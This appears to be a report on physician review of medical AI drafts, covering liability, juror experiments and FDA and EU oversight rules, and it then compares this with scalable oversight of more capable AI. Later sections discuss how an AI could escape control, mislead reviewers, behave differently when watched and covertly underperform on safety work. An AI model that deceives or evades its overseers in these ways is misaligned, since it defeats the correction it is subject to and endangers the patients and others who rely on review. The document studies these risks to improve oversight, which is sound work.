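A rule that makes the reviewer answer for everything can leave them with blame and little control. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the system and the company behind it.

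One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room made it seem closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had acted on misleading information. A doctor who relies on an AI's note can be in a similar position, since the note may record "no abdominal pain" when the patient reported having it.

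The comparison isn't perfect, because the overseeing physician can usually open the transcript. It is fair to expect a doctor to check an alarming symptom in the note against the patient's words, if there is time. It is much less fair to blame the doctor for not noticing that the AI never asked whether the patient was pregnant, unless the omission should have been obvious. When every fact is right but the conclusion is wrong, responsibility depends on whether a competent doctor with the same material and time would have noticed the error.

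The problem gets worse as doctors review more drafts. A doctor who reviews 100 drafts a day for 220 days a year signs 22,000 a year. If one draft in 10,000 contained an error that would seriously injure the patient, that doctor would receive about two such drafts a year. A doctor who caught half of them would still sign about one draft a year that led to a serious injury. Few doctors would accept that record, and few malpractice insurers would want to cover it, even if the AI injured far fewer patients per thousand than ordinary care does.

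### Placing liability on the developer or the hospital

The main alternative is to make the developer or the hospital pay for mistakes, whether or not a doctor signed. They choose how the AI works and how long reviewers have for each draft. They can also see patterns that an individual doctor can't. If the AI regularly misses one drug interaction, each doctor may see the mistake only once, while the developer can find it in thousands of records and fix it for everyone.

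Liability would also give these companies a reason to find out whether review works. Suppose one draft in 10,000 leads to an injury that costs $500,000 in compensation, for an expected cost of $50 per draft. A doctor who earns $150 an hour and spends five minutes on each draft costs $12.50 per draft. If the doctor catches half of the dangerous errors, review saves $25 in expected compensation per draft, more than it costs. If the doctor catches 15%, it saves only $7.50, and the company would do better to improve the screen, hire different reviewers or spend the money on the AI. These figures are invented, and they ignore correct drafts that the reviewer spoils.

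If the signature transfers liability to the doctor, the developer saves the full $50 whether or not the doctor reads the draft. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer that expects courts to follow this reasoning has a financial motive to keep a doctor's approval in the process but little motive to make it meaningful.

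Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms in society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. He added that the responsible party varies from case to case. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, because hospitals can have trouble finding flaws in a product whose workings they can't inspect.

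Patients may find a developer harder to sue than a doctor. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen has warned, Medical Brief reports, that patients could struggle to get information about how an AI works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused the injury. The parties may blame each other, and their contracts may already have shifted liability between them. A malpractice claim is also difficult, but it concerns a named doctor and a standard of care that other doctors can describe to a jury.

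Many injured patients never sue, so even full liability would make a company pay for only part of the harm it causes. A compensation fund that didn't require proof of fault could reach more of them. Developers and hospitals could pay into it according to their error rates, which would keep some of the incentive to improve. A state would still need someone to investigate serious cases, since paying claims alone would not correct the AI.

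### How jurors assign blame

Whatever the formal rule, a doctor's behavior may depend on what a jury would think. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked about 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The mistake was the same in each version, but the role of the AI varied. The table shows the share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care:

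| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had been right and the radiologist had disagreed with it. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, they were only slightly more lenient, if at all, than when the radiologist had worked alone. They tended to be more lenient after learning how often the AI was wrong, particularly in the brain bleed case. A hospital that publishes its AI's false alarm rate may therefore help doctors who had good reason to reject an alarm.

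As a rough calculation, suppose a doctor disagrees with the AI about a possible brain bleed, and *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong. The doctor's chance of being blamed is (1 − *q*) × 73% for overriding the AI and *q* × 50% for deferring to it. The two are equal when *q* is about 59%. If both mistakes would do equal harm, overriding is better for the patient whenever *q* is above 50%. A doctor who cared only about avoiding blame would therefore defer to the AI when *q* is between 50% and about 59%, even though overriding it would be better for the patient. For lung cancer, the upper limit of that range is about 55%.

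The effect is modest, and it might even help if doctors too often override an AI that diagnoses better than they do, as the guardrailed AMIE trial suggested. It also depends on agreement with the AI remaining a partial defense. Jurors might be much less forgiving if the records showed that a doctor had suspected a bleed and signed anyway.

The legal risk also depends on the kind of override. A doctor who adds a scan or a warning to go to the hospital takes little legal risk, but one who deletes cancer from the AI's list leaves a record that will look very bad if the patient turns out to have it. Fear of blame may therefore lead doctors to keep the AI's conclusions and add precautions, which would protect some patients and expose others to needless tests.

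In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient came to harm. Here too, accepting the AI's advice reduced the doctor's perceived liability, but only when the AI recommended standard care. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care offered no similar protection. So jurors don't seem to punish doctors simply for following AI advice to depart from common practice.

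Both experiments asked individuals to judge short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but doctors and insurers also act on what they expect a jury to do. The AMA lists liability for *not* using AI among its concerns for state legislation, and that concern may grow if a hospital's AI becomes known for finding what doctors miss.

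### The American test: can the clinician review the basis?

Regulators can also ask, before anyone is hurt, whether a doctor can oversee the software. In the United States, the answer helps decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a healthcare professional who can independently review the basis for them, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendations. It also can't analyze medical images.

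The FDA explains the test in guidance revised in January 2026. Developers should describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in testing. The software should also tell the clinician about missing or unusual patient data. The revision relaxed a restriction on software that offers only one recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate. A single recommendation is convenient for doctors, but it gives them less to compare than a list does.

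A system like guardrailed AMIE would only partly pass the test. A doctor can use the transcript to verify what the patient said, but can't tell from it why a language model ranked gastritis above stomach cancer, and the model's written reasons may not be the ones that produced the ranking. The doctor could fulfill the rule's purpose by working out the ranking independently, but would then save little time.

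The test is whether a clinician *can* review the basis for a recommendation, not whether clinicians do. The 2022 version of the guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as unsuitable for the exemption because the professional would not have time for an independent review. A doctor with 100 routine drafts to approve may also lack the time, but that shortage comes from the clinic's schedule, which the developer may not control.

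If a developer persuades the FDA that doctors can check its software, the software is exempt from the agency's device review, and patients then depend more heavily on doctors actually checking it. This exemption would be reasonable if doctors who could check the software reliably did so well, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that they often don't.

The FDA is considering other approaches. Owens reports that an August 2026 discussion paper raised the possibility of assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated. This could test the AI's own competence and rely less on its overseer. According to Bettelheim, AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approaches and opposes monitoring after a product's release if it adds burdens regardless of the product's risk. But when an AI depends on a doctor's review, monitoring after release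 is the only way to learn how well that review works in ordinary clinics.

### The European test: can a person override the AI?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk. These include most diagnostic AI that counts as a medical device and needs an outside safety assessment. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

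Article 14 also names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. Article 26 of the Act requires the organization that uses the AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, these provisions come close to meeting the accountability argument's requirement that the reviewer have real power to refuse. They also make the hospital partly responsible for whether the reviewer has that power.

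Knowing about automation bias does little to prevent it. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice made doctors less accurate even though they had been trained on AI. A hospital could comply with much of Article 14 by adding an on-screen warning and a training module, but neither would measure how many errors its doctors caught. Regulators could ask for stronger evidence without changing the article's wording, since "effectively" could reasonably mean that overseers detect a specified share of planted errors.

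| | FDA test | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps decide which software is exempt from device regulation | Sets a design requirement for high-risk AI |
| Main question | Can a professional independently review the basis for a recommendation? | Can a person understand, override and stop the system? |
| Duty on the hospital | None under this test | Competent, trained overseers with authority, under Article 26 |
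| Required error-detection rate | None | None |

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it would apply to them from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year, and in December it proposed that the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to medical devices. Hospitals therefore can't assume that Article 14 will govern the diagnostic AI they are buying now.

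European rules on compensation will apply sooner, as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the manufacturer of a defective AI without proving negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules address several of the obstacles Cohen described and let a patient pursue the developer even if a doctor signed the draft. The patient still has to show that a defect or a causal link is at least likely, and the developer may reply that the doctor should have noticed the error.

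## How far the medical evidence carries to more capable AI

Neither the FDA's test nor Article 14 requires anyone to measure how well a reviewer performs. Safety researchers have measured this in laboratory experiments, mostly using questions whose answers the researchers know and judges who know less than the AI. Their results help separate problems specific to medicine from those that would arise wherever people supervise a more capable AI.

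### Questioning the AI

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from an Anthropic chat assistant that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialized subjects, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants could consult for only five minutes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
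|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, with its best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the AI scored about ten points higher than the AI alone, even though the AI alone did better than people without it. Vaccaro and colleagues later found that when an AI is better than the people using it, the two together usually do worse than the AI alone.

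The way participants worked may explain the difference. They could question the assistant, restart the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer, and ask about each option separately. For the story, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it. The overseers in the guardrailed AMIE trial could search a transcript but could not question the AI.

The results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who could beat the AI unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer of a superhuman AI could not do. They became too confident as well, and when the group's combined answer to an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

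### One adviser or two opponents

A doctor deciding whether to approve an AI's draft is roughly in the position of the judge in what researchers call consultancy, where one AI argues for an answer and a less capable judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same comparison for anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. The main alternative is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend against an equally capable opponent.

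*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, using language models in every role. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and models of equal or lesser ability judged. Judges were more accurate with debate on every kind of task. But in consultancy, the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which no clinic would accept from a diagnostic AI.

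The researchers therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would choose itself. This setup is closer to physician review, but the adviser convinced the judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against the stronger model, judges noticed far more of the stronger model's errors but also rejected somewhat more of its correct answers. As in the earlier break-even calculation, whether adding the second model is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right.

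Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the judge could not see the text the question was about, and letting the judge read the text worked better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most favorable findings on debate come from experiments that withhold reference material in this way. A clinic should therefore give doctors the transcript before giving them a debate between two AIs about it.

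Debate has had some success with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people recruited online to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants were skeptical of mainstream views on the disease. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate, and fell from 61% to 60% after a conversation with a single adviser.

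The paper's breakdown of the single-adviser sessions makes it possible to apply the break-even condition. Judges ended up with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. In the earlier notation, they caught a share *c* = 37% of the errors and spoiled a share *h* = 16% of the correct answers. Rearranging the condition, review improves on the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy *a* satisfies

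*a* < *c*/(*c* + *h*), which here is about 70%.

These judges would make an adviser that was right 60% of the time more accurate, and one that was right 90% of the time less accurate. The accuracy above which oversight does harm would be different for doctors, and perhaps for an AI that made honest mistakes instead of arguing for an assigned falsehood. The same problem can arise in debate. If hearing both sides raises a judge's accuracy to 70%, the judge would still do better to accept the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time.

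A larger and newer experiment also found that debate helped human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgments from 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Judges chose between two answers, so 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy started below 50% because about half of the judges, by design, began with a false belief about the topic.

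When the judges were AI models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. These mixed results are a reason for caution about medical systems in which one AI supervises another.

Neither of the studies with human judges used clinicians. A useful next step would be to plant errors in AI drafts and give half of the doctors a second AI's strongest objections to each draft. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a similar format, in which the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. In medicine, the critic could also point out a question that the first AI never asked. The experiment would need to include correct drafts too, because a critic that always objects may persuade doctors to make good drafts worse.

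### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how much harder oversight becomes as the AI gets further ahead. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

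1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. The researchers' model assumes that skill stays flat until a player is intelligent enough to play, then rises linearly with intelligence, and levels off when more intelligence no longer helps. Skill at tic-tac-toe levels off early, since two perfect players always draw. So an AI can become much more intelligent without getting harder to oversee if the task has a low enough ceiling or the overseer's skill rises faster than the AI's.

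Engels and colleagues fitted this model to four games between language models. They then estimated the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one in turn. Every link must hold. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the last AI, and the best number of links, the estimates were:

| Game | Estimated success |
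|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden enemy in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw deliberately hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others mainly because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. Success generally fell further as the gaps widened.

The percentages are poor forecasts for real systems because the games are simple, the researchers told the models to behave deceptively, and the ratings for general ability come from people's votes on chatbot answers. The idea that a task has a ceiling, above which more ability stops helping, is more useful. Most doctors can reach the ceiling for checking whether a note matches a transcript if they have enough time, so a more capable AI gains little advantage. The ceiling is much higher for deciding which diagnosis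 best fits a confusing set of symptoms.

### When there is no answer key

All of these experiments compare the judge's choice with a known answer. Overseers of advanced AI may have to judge work that has no answer key, such as a research plan. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge such work. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals that a model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored the proposals again. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

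The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models were statistically close to guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of models means little. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model could not search the web, so both had too little basis for their judgments.

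AI does much better at research when an experiment can settle the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem and scored the final result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score.

TASTE measures how often an AI agrees with researchers, so an AI with better judgment than theirs would still lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Utah's figures for prescription renewals also measure agreement. The researchers were not a consistent standard either, since their estimated agreement with one another was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering for confidence. Someone who has to approve an AI's safety research may therefore have less evidence to rely on than a doctor who can wait for a blood test.

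### Six differences between medicine and the general problem

| | Physician review today | Oversight of much more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Small, and reversed on some tasks | Possibly too wide for the overseer to follow the work |
| Does the truth emerge later? | Often, within weeks | Sometimes only after serious harm, or never |
| Are errors independent? | Only partly, because one model treats many patients | Perhaps less so, if copies of one model do much of the work |
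| Is harm confined and reversible? | Usually confined to one patient, not always reversible | Possibly neither |
| Might the AI mislead its reviewer? | The trials gave it no evident reason to | A central concern |
| Does the reviewer know things the AI doesn't? | Often, if the doctor can see the patient or the records | Perhaps little beyond what people want |

The K Health study gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. Raters preferred the AI's recommendations in 20.8% of visits and the doctor's in 11.3%, and scored the two equally in the rest. The AI's lead is about 33 Elo points if a tie counts as half a win, as in chess, or about 106 if ties are excluded. These points are not on the same scale as the general ratings that Engels and colleagues used, but medicine is probably still near the beginning of their curve. Doctors can also understand everything in an AI's draft, even when they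 would have reached a different conclusion.

Doctors find out the correct diagnosis less reliably than the comparison with more capable AI suggests. At Beth Israel, more than half of the final diagnoses rested on a clinician's judgment, without a confirming test. A patient who gets better may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. But heart attacks and cancers usually become apparent eventually, so a hospital can find many of the most serious mistakes.

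Errors that repeat are dangerous because one gap in a model's knowledge can harm patients in every clinic that uses it. But repetition also gives reviewers more chances to catch them. Suppose each doctor has a 15% chance of noticing a particular mistake. If 20 doctors each review a different patient's draft containing that mistake, the chance that they all miss it is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, compared with 85% for a single draft. This calculation holds only if the doctors don't all share the same blind spot, and the discovery helps other patients only if someone collects doctors' reports and corrects the AI.

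Hospitals can learn from mistakes because the harm is usually confined. A patient's death is irreversible, but the hospital can still change the system before the next patient arrives. If an AI's first serious mistake could disable a power grid or spread across thousands of companies, its overseers might not get a second chance.

No medical trial described here found signs that the AI was trying to deceive its reviewer. But if a developer trained an AI on which drafts doctors approved, it would learn to write drafts that doctors approve, including some that are persuasive but wrong, even if no one intended this. Kenton and colleagues warn that training on a weak judge's decisions can strengthen a single adviser's errors in this way. A clinic could check for this by giving reviewers drafts from before and after such training. If they approved more of the new drafts but the drafts were no more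 accurate, the AI would have improved only at persuading them. Outside medicine, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that a model did worse on safety research without disclosing it.

Doctors who see the patient have information that the AI lacks, which probably explains some of the value they still add. Asynchronous oversight removes much of this advantage because the doctor and the AI work from the same conversation, though the doctor may still know which tests the clinic can arrange. If an AI had read millions of documents, its overseer might know less than the AI about almost everything except what people want from it, and that could be hard to put into words.

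### The case for medicine as a test

Laboratory judges have little at stake. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, they earned an hourly wage and no bonus for correct answers. Overseeing physicians can lose their licenses, and their mistakes can injure patients. Researchers can also follow what happens to patients, as the Penda trial did for two weeks, whereas the laboratory studies end when the judge chooses an answer.

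Medicine also exposes failures that short experiments can't. In the study by Carro and colleagues, each human judge read a single debate. None had approved 200 good answers in a row or had an employer counting their decisions. The missed cancers at the screening clinic and Cigna's batch denials are evidence of how oversight can fail when people do it as their regular job.

This is a strong argument for using medicine as a test, but researchers have not yet fully used it that way. Most studies with real patients, such as those at Beth Israel and in Utah, did not measure what share of the AI's errors doctors caught, and most of those that did measure it used written or simulated cases. The screening clinic study came closest to measuring this with real patients, but it didn't involve AI. Planting errors in a hospital's own queue of AI drafts would fill the gap.

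### The objection that medicine is too easy

A skeptic can say that physician review avoids the hardest parts of the problem. The AI isn't working against the doctor, there is often a correct answer that somebody may learn, and the gap in ability between them is small. A method that works under these conditions may fail without them.

The objection most weakens the evidence from medicine's successes. The overseers in the AMIE trial corrected false details by comparing the note with a transcript. This works because the transcript is an accurate record that the AI can't alter. But a deceptive AI could still keep information out of the transcript by not asking about it. Penda's method of having the clinician decide first requires a clinician who can do the task, so it can't help with work that no person can do.

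Utah's gradual withdrawal of review is especially vulnerable because it uses a sample of reviewed renewals to predict how the AI will behave on the rest. That is reasonable if the AI behaves the same way whether or not a doctor will look. If an AI could tell when it was being reviewed and behaved differently, even 250 perfect reviews would provide little reassurance about the unreviewed renewals.

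Most of the oversight failures seen in medicine would probably also occur with more capable AI. Experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions about images they had spent years learning to read, and errors in less familiar material would probably be no easier to catch. The prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, should also remain, because a more accurate AI makes errors rarer.

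If an AI were far more capable than AMIE, and everyone knew it, overseers might stop changing its work. They would then no longer make good diagnoses worse, but they would also catch no errors, so their approval would be nominal.

The break-even condition holds however large the capability gap between an AI and its overseers, because nothing in it is specific to medicine. However, its terms are hard to measure. Researchers can plant errors to test how often overseers catch mistakes that somebody already understands, but this method can't show how often they would catch mistakes too subtle for any person to have invented.

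### The objection that medicine is too particular

Another critic could argue the reverse, that medicine makes oversight look worse than it needs to be. The AMIE trial's overseers had no training, little practice and a limited screen, and they edited notes with billing in mind. Specialists with better tools, whose only job was to check AI, might do much better.

Given this objection, there is no reason to expect another field to reproduce exact figures such as the 40% saving in physician time or the share of hallucinations that junior clinicians found. The experiments with mock jurors carry over least, because they concern malpractice. An employee who approves an AI company's output has no medical license to protect and may never face a jury.

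People outside medicine make the same kinds of mistakes as physicians. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined came from many fields besides medicine. The judges that Rahman and colleagues recruited often made errors by following a single adviser, even though they had no license or billing rules to worry about. The prevalence effect also appeared in volunteers searching pictures for tools.

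Nominal review can also develop outside health insurance, wherever a rule requires a signature and the organization has to pay for the signer's time. An AI company that promised human approval of every important decision would face the same pressure to make each approval quick, especially if a competitor was working faster.

The most important untested part of this objection is whether specialized training would help. The 20 hours of AI training in the Pakistani trial did not prevent automation bias, but that was a general course. Months of practice at finding one system's errors, with the correct answer given after every case, might work better, though the early evidence is not encouraging. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues learned the correct answer after every question, and their accuracy with the AI rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves.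 But they each had just 100 questions on varied subjects, so a doctor who sees the same kinds of cases every day could learn more from feedback.
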